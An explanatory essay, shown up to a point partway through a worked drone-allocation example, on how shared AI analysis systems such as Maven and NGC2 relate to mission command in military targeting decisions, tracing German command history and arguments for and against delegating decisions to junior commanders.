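# Centralized AI analysis and decentralized command in military decisions

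## How a military decision is made, and where AI now enters it

Command and control is the military's term for the authority to direct forces (command) and the means of regulating what they do (control). Traditionally, a commander and staff at each level gathered reports, worked out what they meant and gave orders to the level below. Shared AI systems now do part of this work. They combine data from drones, satellites, radars and ground units, pick out possible targets and propose ways to attack them. Western armies also teach mission command, a doctrine under which a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. Officers and scholars disagree about how well this doctrine fits with shared AI systems, which could help junior commanders decide well on their own or could enable and tempt their superiors to decide for them.

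### From a sensor report to an order

Armies are organized in levels called echelons. In the US Army, a company has roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. Several companies make a battalion, several battalions a brigade, several brigades a division, and several divisions a corps. A joint force commander above them directs land, air and naval forces together. Military writers use "the edge" to mean the units in contact with the enemy and the junior commanders who lead them.

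The U.S. Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), divides targeting into four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. Deciding comes before detecting because the commander has to settle a good part of the decision in advance. Suppose a brigade's drone films what looks like an enemy artillery battery. Before the drone took off, the brigade commander had approved a ranked list of the enemy assets whose loss would most help the plan, the standards a report must meet before anyone treats what it describes as a target, and a matrix setting out how and when to attack each kind of target.

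The drone's report goes to the brigade's intelligence section, where analysts check how reliable the source is, how precisely it fixes the location and how old the information is. The manual also uses an artillery battery as its example. An attack by cannon might require the battery's position to within 150 meters, while a kilometer might do for attack aircraft. The analysts also compare the report's age with the battery's "dwell time", which is how long such a unit normally stays in one place. If the report is older than that, they have to verify it again. If the report isn't accurate or recent enough, the battery is only a "suspected target", and someone must confirm it before anyone fires. A report that passes goes to the fire support element, the cell that matches targets to weapons. If the battery is on the commander's list, within range and lawful to attack under the rules of engagement,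 the guns can fire under the guidance the commander has already given. The staff then assesses the damage and recommends whether to attack again.

Who may decide depends on the target as well as on rank. A company or battalion commander can usually engage the enemy directly ahead with the unit's own weapons, within the rules of engagement. For planned targeting, the U.S. Army gives the commander final approval authority, and the commander can delegate approvals to subordinates or withhold them. If the battery is beyond the range of the brigade's guns, the brigade "nominates" it, or asks the division to strike it on the brigade's behalf. Once the division accepts, it is responsible for the target through execution. The division can nominate targets to the corps in the same way.

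Other decisions begin higher up. Only the joint force commander designates "time-sensitive targets", which are so valuable and fleeting, or so dangerous, that the commander reserves sensors and weapons for them. Striking an enemy leader, or a site where many civilians would be at risk, may require approval from the joint force commander or someone higher, even if a battalion's own scouts found the target. Preparing a target can take minutes to hours at the tactical level and weeks to months at the joint level.

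### The decision loop and the machine's share of it

The usual shorthand for this process is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, then observing again. Orienting means interpreting observations in light of experience and circumstances. Boyd argued that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. In the case of the battery, the drone's film is observation and the analysts' checks are orientation. The fire support element makes part of the decision, and the commander made the rest earlier.

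Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that Boyd's loop traces the steps of a single decision-maker and leaves out the boundaries of authorization, the dealings between echelons and the flow of information among them. When a brigade nominates a target to a division, there are two loops, and the brigade's pauses to wait for the division's. Richard and colleagues describe such arrangements by who has the right to decide, who communicates with whom, and who knows what, a scheme they take from the command theorists Alberts and Hayes. In principle, an army can change any one of these without changing the others.

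AI has entered the loop mainly through decision-support systems, which are software that detects, predicts, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate hand-built decision trees; the newer ones learn their patterns from data. In Boyd's terms, they help first with observing and orienting, by sifting raw intelligence and assembling a coherent picture, and then with deciding, by generating and ranking courses of action. Wood and colleagues also insist on separating software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets, because an objection to one may not apply to the other. For example, a commander needs different safeguards against errors in a program that counts vehicles in a photograph than in one that proposes which vehicle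 to bomb.

In the battery example, computer vision marks the guns in the drone's video. Fusion software checks the video against radar returns or intercepted signals and puts the result on a map. A ranking algorithm lists the weapons that could reach the battery in time, and a language model can draft a plan or summarize the reports. People still confirm that the marked objects are guns, approve the target, choose the weapon and give the order. They also write and approve the priorities and standards set beforehand.

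Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the US command for the Middle East, told the media in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage. That leaves open how much a person does before approving. In *Special Report*, written for the defense publisher Janes, Rozouvan reports that representatives of the software company Palantir said its platform could make the remaining connections from sensor to weapon once a person approves a target. In one example, the platform sends the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on over a phone or tablet link. Palantir has an interest in showing how much its product can automate, and its UK defense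 lead told Janes that each military chooses how much to automate, within the law. Still, the examples show that a rule requiring human approval can be met with very different amounts of human work.

### Maven and Next Generation Command and Control

The most widely used of these systems in the US military is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Palantir is the system's main software contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of it. Maven takes in drone video, satellite imagery, radar data, intercepted signals and documents, along with the positions and condition of friendly forces. The version at the Middle East command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS the number has since risen significantly.

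The user sees a shared, continuously updated map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and the user confirms or rejects the labels. For a chosen target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the program. Language models also let the user ask questions in ordinary English, search for patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action.

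Before Maven, staffs did this work on several disconnected systems, moving detections from one to the next by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the number of systems at "eight or nine" in March 2026, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gave it as "six, eight, ten" in September. By then the software had also spread beyond targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its uses.

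Maven's user base has grown even faster than its functions, rising fivefold in sixteen months. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The totals are not broken down by echelon or by whether users work on targets.

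Access to Maven is widening, as the Marine Corps shows. Its 2025 license covered only specified commands, and only on the military's secret-level network. Terrill (2026) explains in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that an agreement effective October 1, 2026 made Maven available to the whole service, including reserves, on any network a Marine may use. The official message, quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, offers accounts to personnel "at any echelon". Use lags behind access. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training summit in August, a small share of a service with well over 150,000 active members. Some of that use is now routine, however, because Marines file their situation reports through a Maven application that replaced the manual process.

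The Pentagon is treating Maven as permanent. A March 2026 memo directed officials to make it a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget, and put it under the Chief Digital and AI Office. That office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to a department notice carried by Newsroom America. The U.S. Army is also adding Maven to the curriculum at its School of Advanced Military Studies and its School of Command Preparation, which train future planners and commanders.

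The Army's other large project, Next Generation Command and Control, is a network and a common store of data on which many applications, including AI applications, are meant to run. It will replace the separate systems the Army now uses to manage artillery fire, logistics and airspace. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) describes four layers. The transport layer carries the data, for instance through satellite antennas, and the infrastructure layer supplies the computing, including servers that process data at forward positions. The data layer and the applications sit on top of these. This design allows the Army to run analysis close to the front, in a distant data center, or both.

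The Army's new battlefield command system is still a prototype, but the Army has begun to distribute it. About 10,000 participants joined a ten-day exercise that tested it in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, where a small-unit leader could follow the unit's advance on one of the system's devices. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division had worked with the prototype, called it "functional but not optimized", as Terrill (2026) reports in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*. Some of the hardware performed poorly in the heat. III Armored Corps, in Texas, is receiving only two of the system's four layers for now, transport and infrastructure. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, is due to get all four, starting with software in October.

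The defense company Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue work on the data foundation (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army has asked for $904 million for the project in fiscal 2027. In October, when Congress had not yet approved the funds, the commander of I Corps said that equipping the whole corps by the end of that fiscal year would depend on the resources available. Nine companies received a further $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

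### Central analysis is not central authority

"Centralized" can describe where a force does its analysis or where it makes its decisions, and people often use the word for both at once. Central analysis means that one shared system combines data and produces recommendations for many units. Decision authority is the right to choose and order an action. Analysis and decision authority can each be central or local, and all four combinations occur.

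| | Central decision authority | Local decision authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central analysis | Theater-wide intelligence locates a mobile missile launcher; the joint force commander validates it as a time-sensitive target and commits weapons to it. | A shared system fuses data from many sensors and sends a target to a soldier's phone; the soldier approves or rejects it. |
| Local analysis | A battalion's scouts find and identify an enemy leader's shelter; the strike must wait for the joint force commander's approval. | A brigade's own drone and analysts find an artillery battery; the brigade's guns fire on its commander's guidance. |

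The spread of Maven moves forces from the lower row to the upper one, but does not by itself move them between columns. A Marine company and the headquarters three levels above it can now open the same map. Through the approvals they delegate or withhold, commanders still decide which of the two may order a strike, and they could keep every approval where it was before the software arrived.

The separation is less clean in practice than in the table. A commander who picks from a ranked list of three weapons makes the decision, but whatever produced the list has already narrowed it. Richard and colleagues find the same effect in AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without instructions for each. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which such agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An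 agent that chooses which sources to consult also determines what information the commander has. Richard and colleagues count this as a transfer of decision rights, which can happen without anyone in the organization deciding on it.

There are three positions on these arrangements. Defenders of mission command hold that the commander closest to the fighting should decide, and that depending on a central system will erode that commander's freedom and ability to do so. Advocates of central AI analysis argue that a shared system can combine more data than any single unit's staff, and do it faster, and that a force that doesn't organize itself around this advantage will lose to one that does. A third group would centralize the analysis but leave the decisions local, as in the upper right cell of the table, and believes armies can keep that arrangement stable under the pressure of war.

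Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact. Do commanders who see more of the battle delegate more, or intervene more? Can units carry on when the enemy jams or cuts their links to the shared system? How much does a force risk when one attack, one supplier's failure or one faulty model can affect every unit at once? Do the people who approve a machine's recommendations actually check them? Do junior commanders who use such advice every day keep the judgment they would need without it?

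## The case for letting subordinates decide: mission command and its history

Defenders of mission command begin with the limits of any one commander's knowledge. The US Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) rests on the premise that "no single person is ever sufficiently informed to make every important decision", and that no single person could keep up with the number of decisions in combat. Mission command lets subordinates choose their methods because the people on the spot often understand a battle better than their superiors do, and can act on a threat or a passing chance if they don't have to ask first.

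Some defenders claim more for mission command than the Army does. In *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, the historian Jörg Muth says the German original is widely regarded as the best command philosophy in military history. Muth limits the claim to winning battles and tells readers interested in strategy to look elsewhere. The case for mission command is more than a century older than AI, and it depends partly on whether its defenders have the history right, because they rely so heavily on German experience.

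### From Jena to NATO

In October 1806 Napoleon's army crushed the Prussians in a single day, at Jena and Auerstedt. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) begins a history of German command with the contrast between the two sides at Jena. The night before the battle, the French marshal Lannes had seized a bridgehead over the river Saale on his own initiative. Another marshal, Ney, pushed his troops into the line without orders and got so far ahead that neighboring units had to fight their way through to relieve him. Meanwhile, a Prussian division halted within range of French skirmishers and formed up as if on parade.

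The reformers who rebuilt the army, Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, created a General Staff whose officers learned to state an objective clearly and leave room for the subordinate's judgment. Commanders also had more reason to delegate because armies had grown too large to direct from a hilltop, as Frederick the Great had done, and better rifles and artillery forced troops to spread out beyond the reach of an officer's voice. Progress was uneven, however. Under the drill regulations of 1812, skirmishers were already expected to rely on their own judgment, but the regulations of 1847 went back to prescribed formations.

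Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the General Staff in 1857, put the practice into words. According to Muth, he was appalled by how much paper his officers used for orders in an 1858 war game, and he ruled that an order should contain only what the subordinate cannot determine alone. In his *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869, Moltke added that the higher the authority, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below supplying more detail. He thought it absurd for an officer to wait for orders when none could arrive. But he also thought an officer usually did most good by carrying out a superior's will, so he meant initiative to serve the plan.

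Prussia and its allies beat France in 1870. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023), a Russian general who studied the war was the first neutral observer to credit the victory to the "officially recognized and obligatory independence of the subordinate leaders".

The drill regulations of 1888 made that independence a general rule down to small units. A battalion commander was to give each company a mission and override its officers only when an obvious mistake might pull the battle in the wrong direction. In a foreword, Emperor Wilhelm II threatened to retire officers who restricted the freedom the regulations gave. Anyone who broke the parade rules faced punishment, but an officer who misunderstood the part on battle was to receive instruction. The 1906 edition made disobedience a duty in some cases. A subordinate had to depart from an order that events had overtaken, report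 having done so and accept full responsibility. Sonnenberger finds the word Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics", in use from that year.

*Truppenführung*, the German army's manual of 1933, extended the demand for independent thought to the youngest soldier, because troops scattered across a battlefield that looked empty often had nobody nearby to direct them. A leader had to allow subordinates freedom of action unless this endangered the leader's intent, but could not delegate decisions for which the leader was personally responsible.

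The US Army came to all this late and at second hand. As Fazekas (2023), in *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, relates, American officers trying to improve their army's leadership studied how German commanders had fought on the Eastern Front, and built what they took from it into a doctrine called AirLand Battle. The Army dates its preference for the style to the 1980s. "Mission command", a loose translation, entered British doctrine in 1995 and US Army doctrine in 2003. By 2012 the Army was using the phrase for a philosophy, a preferred method and a whole category of staff work and equipment, which confused its own officers, and the 2019 manual cut it back to one meaning. (Air forces and navies draw the line between central control and local freedom differently.)

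NATO now defines mission command as a philosophy of "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that this wording is nearly empty, since even the Russian army, with its detailed orders from above, leaves the execution to subordinates. On a stricter reading, a superior should centralize only the intent and whatever else cannot be left to subordinates. The essay quotes John Boyd, who devised the decision loop, comparing the German arrangement to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's purpose and the superior grants wide freedom over the means in return.

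### What each side owes the other

ADP 6-0 lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. To see how they work together, suppose a brigade commander sends a company to seize a bridge so that the brigade can cross a river by nightfall. The company finds the bridge destroyed, but its scouts discover an unguarded ford upstream.

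The commander's intent allows the captain to use the ford. It briefly states the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end, and sometimes the main tasks the force must carry out. Commanders write it themselves, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Here the order to seize the bridge no longer serves its purpose, but the intent, to have a brigade across the river by nightfall, still applies. A mission order likewise assigns a result and leaves out the method. The Army's model is a letter Ulysses Grant sent William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and do what damage he could beyond it, but left him "free to execute it in your own way". Sherman replied six days later with his own plan.

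Disciplined initiative is the duty to follow orders until they no longer suit the situation, and then to act within the commander's intent. The captain should consider whether going to the ford would disrupt the rest of the operation. The captain reports before going if there is time, and afterwards if there isn't or the radio is dead. Subordinates who are unsure whether to ask or to seize a fleeting opportunity should act, provided that doing so fits the commander's intent.

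The remaining principles make this safe enough to try. The captain has to be competent, and the brigade commander has to believe it. They need a shared understanding of the situation and a shared professional vocabulary. The brigade commander also has to accept risk, because ADP 6-0 allows commanders to delegate authority but never responsibility, and so remains accountable if the company loses its vehicles in the ford.

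The same doctrine still calls for control from above. Control should be tighter when several units must act in close sequence, as in a helicopter assault, a minefield breach or a river crossing under fire, and looser in a pursuit. So under the Army's own doctrine, the brigade's crossing may need more central direction than the company's search for a way across.

### Why the captain should decide

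The ford is unguarded now, but an enemy patrol may be there in half an hour. The captain also knows things that never reach a map, such as which platoon is exhausted and which sergeant can be trusted to cross first. Roger McDermott, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that a blue icon on a digital display can show a headquarters where a company is, but not necessarily whether its leader has slept in two days or whether the soldiers trust their newest replacements. Defenders of mission command therefore hold that much of the knowledge needed for a decision is local and goes out of date quickly.

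Passing knowledge of a situation up the chain of command loses some of it. Hill and Niemi (2017) give perhaps the clearest version of this argument in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, though they go on to attack the doctrine. Suppose knowledge shrinks at each level. If the brigade commander decides as fast as the captain, the commander's decision will be worse because it rests on less knowledge. If the commander tries to decide as well as the captain, the decision will be slower because the brigade must first rebuild the picture the captain already has. Either way, the force adapts less well than if the captain had decided.

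Waiting for orders can also cause harmful delays. In 1916 a German staff officer, Fritz von Lossberg, found that under battle conditions a message took eight to ten hours to travel one way between the front line and a division's headquarters. The army responded by letting the battalion commander at the front withdraw troops from the outpost zone or order a counterattack without asking. It also put reinforcements under his command, even if the officer leading them was senior to him. At Königgrätz, the battle that decided Prussia's war with Austria in 1866, General von Bonin had permission to advance with his corps but waited for orders from his direct superior, and his leading troops did not move until 9:30 in the morning. General von Alvensleben, also on the Prussian side, had just been ordered to take up defensive positions, but he answered a neighbor's appeal for help and arrived in time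 to relieve the first crisis of the battle. The king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery.

A superior who takes over such decisions also cannot attend to everything. Moltke thought the benefit of constant personal intervention was "largely illusory" because a commander who does the subordinates' work destroys their effectiveness and takes on more tasks than one person can perform.

The last part of the argument is that junior leaders who make decisions every day are ready to make them when the headquarters is destroyed or an enemy jams the radios, while leaders trained to wait for orders are not. ADP 6-0 describes how high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily in July 1943. Small groups attacked whatever was near them, cut telephone lines and set up roadblocks, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. According to Moltke, Prussian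 brigades at Spicheren in 1870 could still attack after losing more than a fifth of their men, although the fighting had killed or wounded 234 officers.

Better communications weaken some of these arguments more than others. Live video from a drone over the ford could show the brigade commander much of what the captain sees within seconds, so less information would be lost in reporting and the delay would be shorter. Video would help less with the commander's limited attention, though software that sorts the incoming reports might, and it would not help a company that had lost its link.

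### A late order in 1915 and a slow counterattack in 1940

Aleksandr Svechin, later a prominent Russian military theorist, left a post at Russia's General Headquarters in August 1915 to command the 6th Finnish Rifle Regiment. His troops were nothing like the army that headquarters imagined. McDermott, who translated Svechin's account, describes how communications broke down near Buividy as the Germans pressed forward. Higher headquarters told Svechin to stay where he was and support the flank of a neighboring corps. By the time the instruction reached him, the situation had changed and his regiment had been withdrawing for hours, but the division's headquarters still sent him what amounted to a reprimand.

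When Svechin confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of what Svechin had done. The headquarters had written the rebuke largely to protect itself in its dealings with the other formation. When Svechin was ordered to fall back on August 29–30, during the same campaign, the division was in confusion. He left the withdrawal to his battalion commanders and mostly watched. The regiment broke contact, brought out its equipment and reached the new line in good order.

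The case rests on one officer's recollection, and it does not establish whether the neighboring corps would have been better off if the order had arrived in time and Svechin had obeyed it. A modern radio would have prevented the delay, but headquarters would still have wanted to protect its record, which was the reason for the reprimand. McDermott thinks that motive still applies.

Defenders of mission command usually cite the French army of 1940 as their example of centralized command. Sonnenberger notes that during the First World War the Allies responded to trench fighting by centralizing command, writing more elaborate artillery plans and tying the infantry to them, while the Germans pushed decisions down to lower ranks. The French built their interwar doctrine on that experience and called it methodical battle. Infantry and tanks advanced a short distance under scheduled artillery fire,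 stopped on a set line while the guns caught up, and went on when senior officers, who held the artillery and the reserves, gave the order. The French had good reasons for this approach. It limited casualties after a war that had killed well over a million Frenchmen, and it suited conscripts with short training, but it depended on the enemy leaving time for each step.

German infantry crossed the Meuse at Sedan on the afternoon of May 13, 1940. That evening the French corps commander assigned tanks and infantry to counterattack, but the officers in charge waited for orders and for units to get into place. The attack began only the next morning, when German tanks were crossing too, and it failed. Also on May 14, General Heinz Guderian, commanding the German corps, turned west toward the open country behind the French, without his superior's approval and before his bridgehead was secure.

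The contrast is real, but it explains less of the outcome than defenders of mission command claim. The French division holding the sector consisted of older, poorly equipped reservists. The Germans had concentrated their armor there and had exceptional air support. A French army with Prussian habits of command might have counterattacked twelve hours sooner and still lost.

### When initiative went wrong

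Guderian's conduct that week also shows how far initiative could go. His superior, General von Kleist, ordered a halt on May 15, and Guderian ignored it. When Kleist confronted him in person two days later, Guderian asked to be relieved. Kleist agreed but reinstated him within hours. Guderian was then told to send forward only strong reconnaissance, but he kept attacking and ran a telephone cable to his command post so that German signals intelligence would not notice how far he had moved. The army forgave him because he won. Sonnenberger observes that such cases suggest a troubling rule, that one can tell justified initiative from destructive disobedience only by the result.

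Prussian commanders had already made independent decisions that went badly. In August 1870 Moltke planned for one army to hold the French in front while another, under General von Steinmetz, struck their flank. Steinmetz marched straight at the French at Spicheren instead. His troops blocked the roads reserved for the other army, cut its leading units off from its main body and ruined the plan to encircle the French just inside their border. The Prussians won the battle but lost twice as many men as the French. Twelve days later, near Gravelotte, Steinmetz attacked head-on before the decisive flanking attack had begun, and his army suffered terrible losses.

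Moltke responded by taking back control where he needed it. He replaced general directives with explicit orders and assigned each army its roads. The third German army, operating farther away, kept its freedom, and Moltke restored the others' freedom once the French were in retreat. Yet when the General Staff later published these episodes to instruct officers, it passed no judgment on Steinmetz's march to Spicheren. It also praised a corps commander who in 1864 had attacked a Danish river crossing a day early, failed, and lost nearly 200 men. The editors chose and described their cases to encourage initiative, so the German official record is a selective source of evidence for mission command.

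The gravest case came in 1914. Three German armies were to sweep side by side through Belgium and northern France and roll up the French left, so each army's movements depended on the others'. Moltke's nephew, also named Helmuth, now held his uncle's post. He directed the armies from Koblenz and then Luxembourg, far behind the advance, and left much of the coordination to the commander of one of the three. On September 1 and 2 his headquarters heard nothing from the two armies nearest Paris. On the evening of the 2nd he changed the plan and ordered the outermost army, under Alexander von Kluck, to follow its neighbor and guard the flank. Kluck had already decided to swing across the neighbor's path and attack a French army he hoped to catch. This move exposed the whole advance to an attack from Paris. Meanwhile, the commander of the third army gave his men a day of rest and kept to it after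 learning that a gap was opening beside him. The gap grew to 30 kilometers. French and British troops came through the gaps in the German line, and on September 9 the Germans began to retreat.

Defenders of mission command can fairly point out that nobody was keeping the intent current, and that the equipment made this hard to do. According to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, as late as September 3 telephone wires from headquarters reached only as far as the Luxembourg border, and the two most important armies had such unreliable radio contact that they depended on messengers and liaison officers. The elder Moltke had faced a similar problem and solved it by giving orders. But the episode also exposes a weakness in the premise that local commanders know best. Kluck knew more than anyone about what lay in front of him, but the danger came from the space between the German armies and from the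 French force gathering at Paris, and seeing all of it required combining several commanders' reports. Advocates of central analysis build their case on this kind of knowledge, which exists only at the center.

### How much of the German story is true

Historians have grown wary of the Auftragstaktik tradition. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Marco Sigg calls the state of the literature "interpretation anarchy" and that Antulio Echevarria complains that military publications have greatly abused the term. Fazekas cites Robert Citino and Ricardo Herrera for the view that Auftragstaktik as American doctrine describes it never existed, and that German officers discussing command wrote instead about the independence of subordinates. Sonnenberger traces the German regulations in some detail, and the word itself from 1906, so the dispute is more about how consistently the Germans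 practiced independence, and how much it explains, than about whether they valued it.

The evidence on practice is mixed. Rickard (2022), in *The Full Will of the Commander*, argues that German commanders in the Second World War controlled operations and subordinates more closely than the accepted account suggests. A Task & Purpose article is harsher about the First World War, arguing that German command was authoritarian by default and that real Auftragstaktik lasted only a few months. That is hard to reconcile with the freedom Kluck had, though an army commander's latitude is weak evidence of a captain's. According to the article, pretending to delegate did its own harm, because subordinates who were told they were free and then second-guessed by their superiors never knew where their authority ended.

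In December 1941 Hitler forbade all withdrawals on the Eastern Front on pain of court martial. When General Hans von Sponeck pulled his troops back in the Crimea that month to save them from encirclement, a tribunal sentenced him to death. Hitler commuted the sentence to prison, but Heinrich Himmler had Sponeck shot in 1944. Junior German leaders continued to show initiative, but the army no longer reliably protected them when they did.

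War on the Rocks quotes an American veteran who had fought the Germans and was more impressed by how constantly their commanders talked to one another during combat and by their active leadership on the battlefield. He agreed that initiative is vital when a plan fails and communications break down, but he called the claims he heard about how much freedom subordinates should always have "absolute non-stop rubbish". If he and Rickard are right, the Germans fought well while combining local initiative with close supervision, so their record is poor evidence for delegating as much as possible, and defenders must rely more on the logic of their argument than on the German example.

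### The price in training and trust

Muth is enthusiastic about mission command, but he insists that a doctrine that depends on junior officers' judgment is only as good as those officers. Prussian officers argued about Auftragstaktik for some thirty years before the army adopted it, and Moltke sat in on classes at the military schools and corrected the teachers. German instructors used role-playing exercises and problems that forced students to make a decision, and they removed those who were slow or hesitant. Muth thinks mission command will exist only on paper in the US Army unless it makes similar changes to how it selects and educates officers.

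The US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* reports that General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of the Army's training and doctrine, also said before the 2019 manual appeared that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Layers of mandatory training had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead. War Room, the Army War College's journal, describes the same conflict between the doctrine and barracks bureaucracy. Officers get little practice at departing from an attack plan if they need permission to change a training schedule.

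This objection concerns feasibility and doesn't show that central control would work better. It does mean that central control should be compared with mission command as armies actually practice it, with officers of uneven ability and incomplete trust. Defenders of mission command share a separate worry that AI advice might further erode junior leaders' skill.

### Hill and Niemi's case against a default

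Hill, a professor at the Army War College, and Niemi, an Army colonel, accept that delegation is often right. But they argue that the Army should decide how to command based on the circumstances, rather than assume decentralization from the start.

They find the historical argument selective. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because nobody inside the formation made independent decisions. In the early modern period, Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus won battles by controlling musketeers more tightly so that they fired together. Technology has sometimes favored delegation and sometimes central control.

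Hill and Niemi also dispute the value of speed. They note that George Custer exercised mission command at the Little Bighorn, where he led his men to destruction, while the Roman general Fabius saved his city from Hannibal by refusing to be hurried. A fast decision helps only if it is a good one. They distinguish knowing what is happening, which sensors and networks are making widely possible, from understanding why it is happening and what to do about it. That understanding remains scarce, and the person who has it may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Mission command, applied without thought, would prevent the army from extending the reach of its best minds. They also expect automation to move control up the chain of command, because a junior officer could not usefully intervene in a swarm of robots that coordinate at machine speed.

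Instead of a default, they propose "flexive command", which gives each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time. Who that is depends on how fast the decisions come and whether anyone can control their pace, how complex the problem is, how hard it is to communicate, and what failure would mean politically and strategically. Decisions about a naval blockade that might start a nuclear war belong near the top of the chain of command, while those in a fast fight among many scattered units, full of details that reports don't capture, belong near the bottom.

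Part of this criticism no longer applies, because Hill and Niemi were writing about the 2012 doctrine. The 2019 manual promotes decentralized execution "appropriate to the situation" and lists considerations much like theirs, including the level of risk, the need to synchronize units, legal and ethical ambiguity, and how well trained the subordinates are. The two sides now disagree mostly about how much of the knowledge needed for a decision can be sent to headquarters. Hill and Niemi treat local detail that the network doesn't capture as one factor among several, and expect better sensors to reduce it. McDermott thinks a battlefield can become more transparent without anyone at headquarters understanding it better, because sensors are poorly suited to detecting fatigue, fear and trust.

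Defenders also argue that letting subordinates decide should remain the default. Flexive command requires someone to judge, before each decision and in time, who understands the situation best. That person will usually be the superior, who may be least able to see what the captain at the ford can see. When the link is cut, the captain can't work through the four questions with headquarters and will do whatever the army has made habitual. A captain whose superiors have been taking back the important decisions is likely to wait for orders.

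## The case for central AI analysis

A captain who finds an unguarded ford knows that stretch of river better than anyone at headquarters, but may not know that another company has found a better crossing or that the division has promised its last attack helicopters to a different brigade. Advocates of central analysis care about this knowledge of the wider situation, which no single unit has and which the German armies lacked in September 1914.

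Supporters of central analysis argue that some facts appear only when someone combines reports from many units, and that a force gets more out of its few aircraft and sensors if it assigns them together. Neither claim requires headquarters to have better judgment than a captain in the field. AI strengthens both claims because software can go through more reports and compare more plans than any staff can.

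### Combining what different units see

Sensors now collect far more than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before software like Maven, people spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it. Both men had a product or program to promote, but the backlog was real. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage.

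Pooling intelligence helps most when no single report is good enough to act on. Suppose one brigade's radar picks up a vehicle that could be a missile launcher or a fuel truck, and a neighboring brigade intercepts a radio call from a launcher crew somewhere within a few kilometers. Neither report would meet the standards for a target on its own, but the two together might if someone has both.

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a program the National Security Agency built in Iraq in 2007, when roadside bombs were a growing threat to American troops. The program combined intercepted signals with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. Information that had taken days or weeks to reach the troops now took hours or even minutes. These times don't show how many bombs the troops avoided, and Goldman works for the agency. The program was central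 in that one system served the whole theater, but it processed the data in Iraq, and some of the gain in speed came from doing the analysis near the fighting.

In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. The corps did so with roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. I would not expect staffing to fall a full hundredfold in combat, because war is harder than an exercise and a wartime headquarters needs night shifts and liaison officers that an exercise can do without.

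 Even a tenth of it would free a great many people for other work.

### Two drones and two search areas

Once a force knows which areas to search, it has to decide which of its few drones to send to each. Suppose a division has two drones, flown by different brigades, and two areas where the enemy may have hidden launchers. A successful search is worth 10 points to the division in the northern area and 8 in the southern area. Drone 1 has a good radar and does well in both. Drone 2 has only a camera, which works less well in the southern area because it is wooded. A drone's expected value in an area is its chance of success there multiplied by the value of a successful search.

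| | North (worth 10) | South (worth 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |
| Drone 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 |

If each crew chooses alone, both go north, because 9.0 is more than 6.4 and 8.0 is more than 2.4. The division gets the 10 points only once, however many drones succeed. If the drones succeed or fail independently, the chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent. The expected value is therefore 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, only 0.8 more than with the first drone alone.

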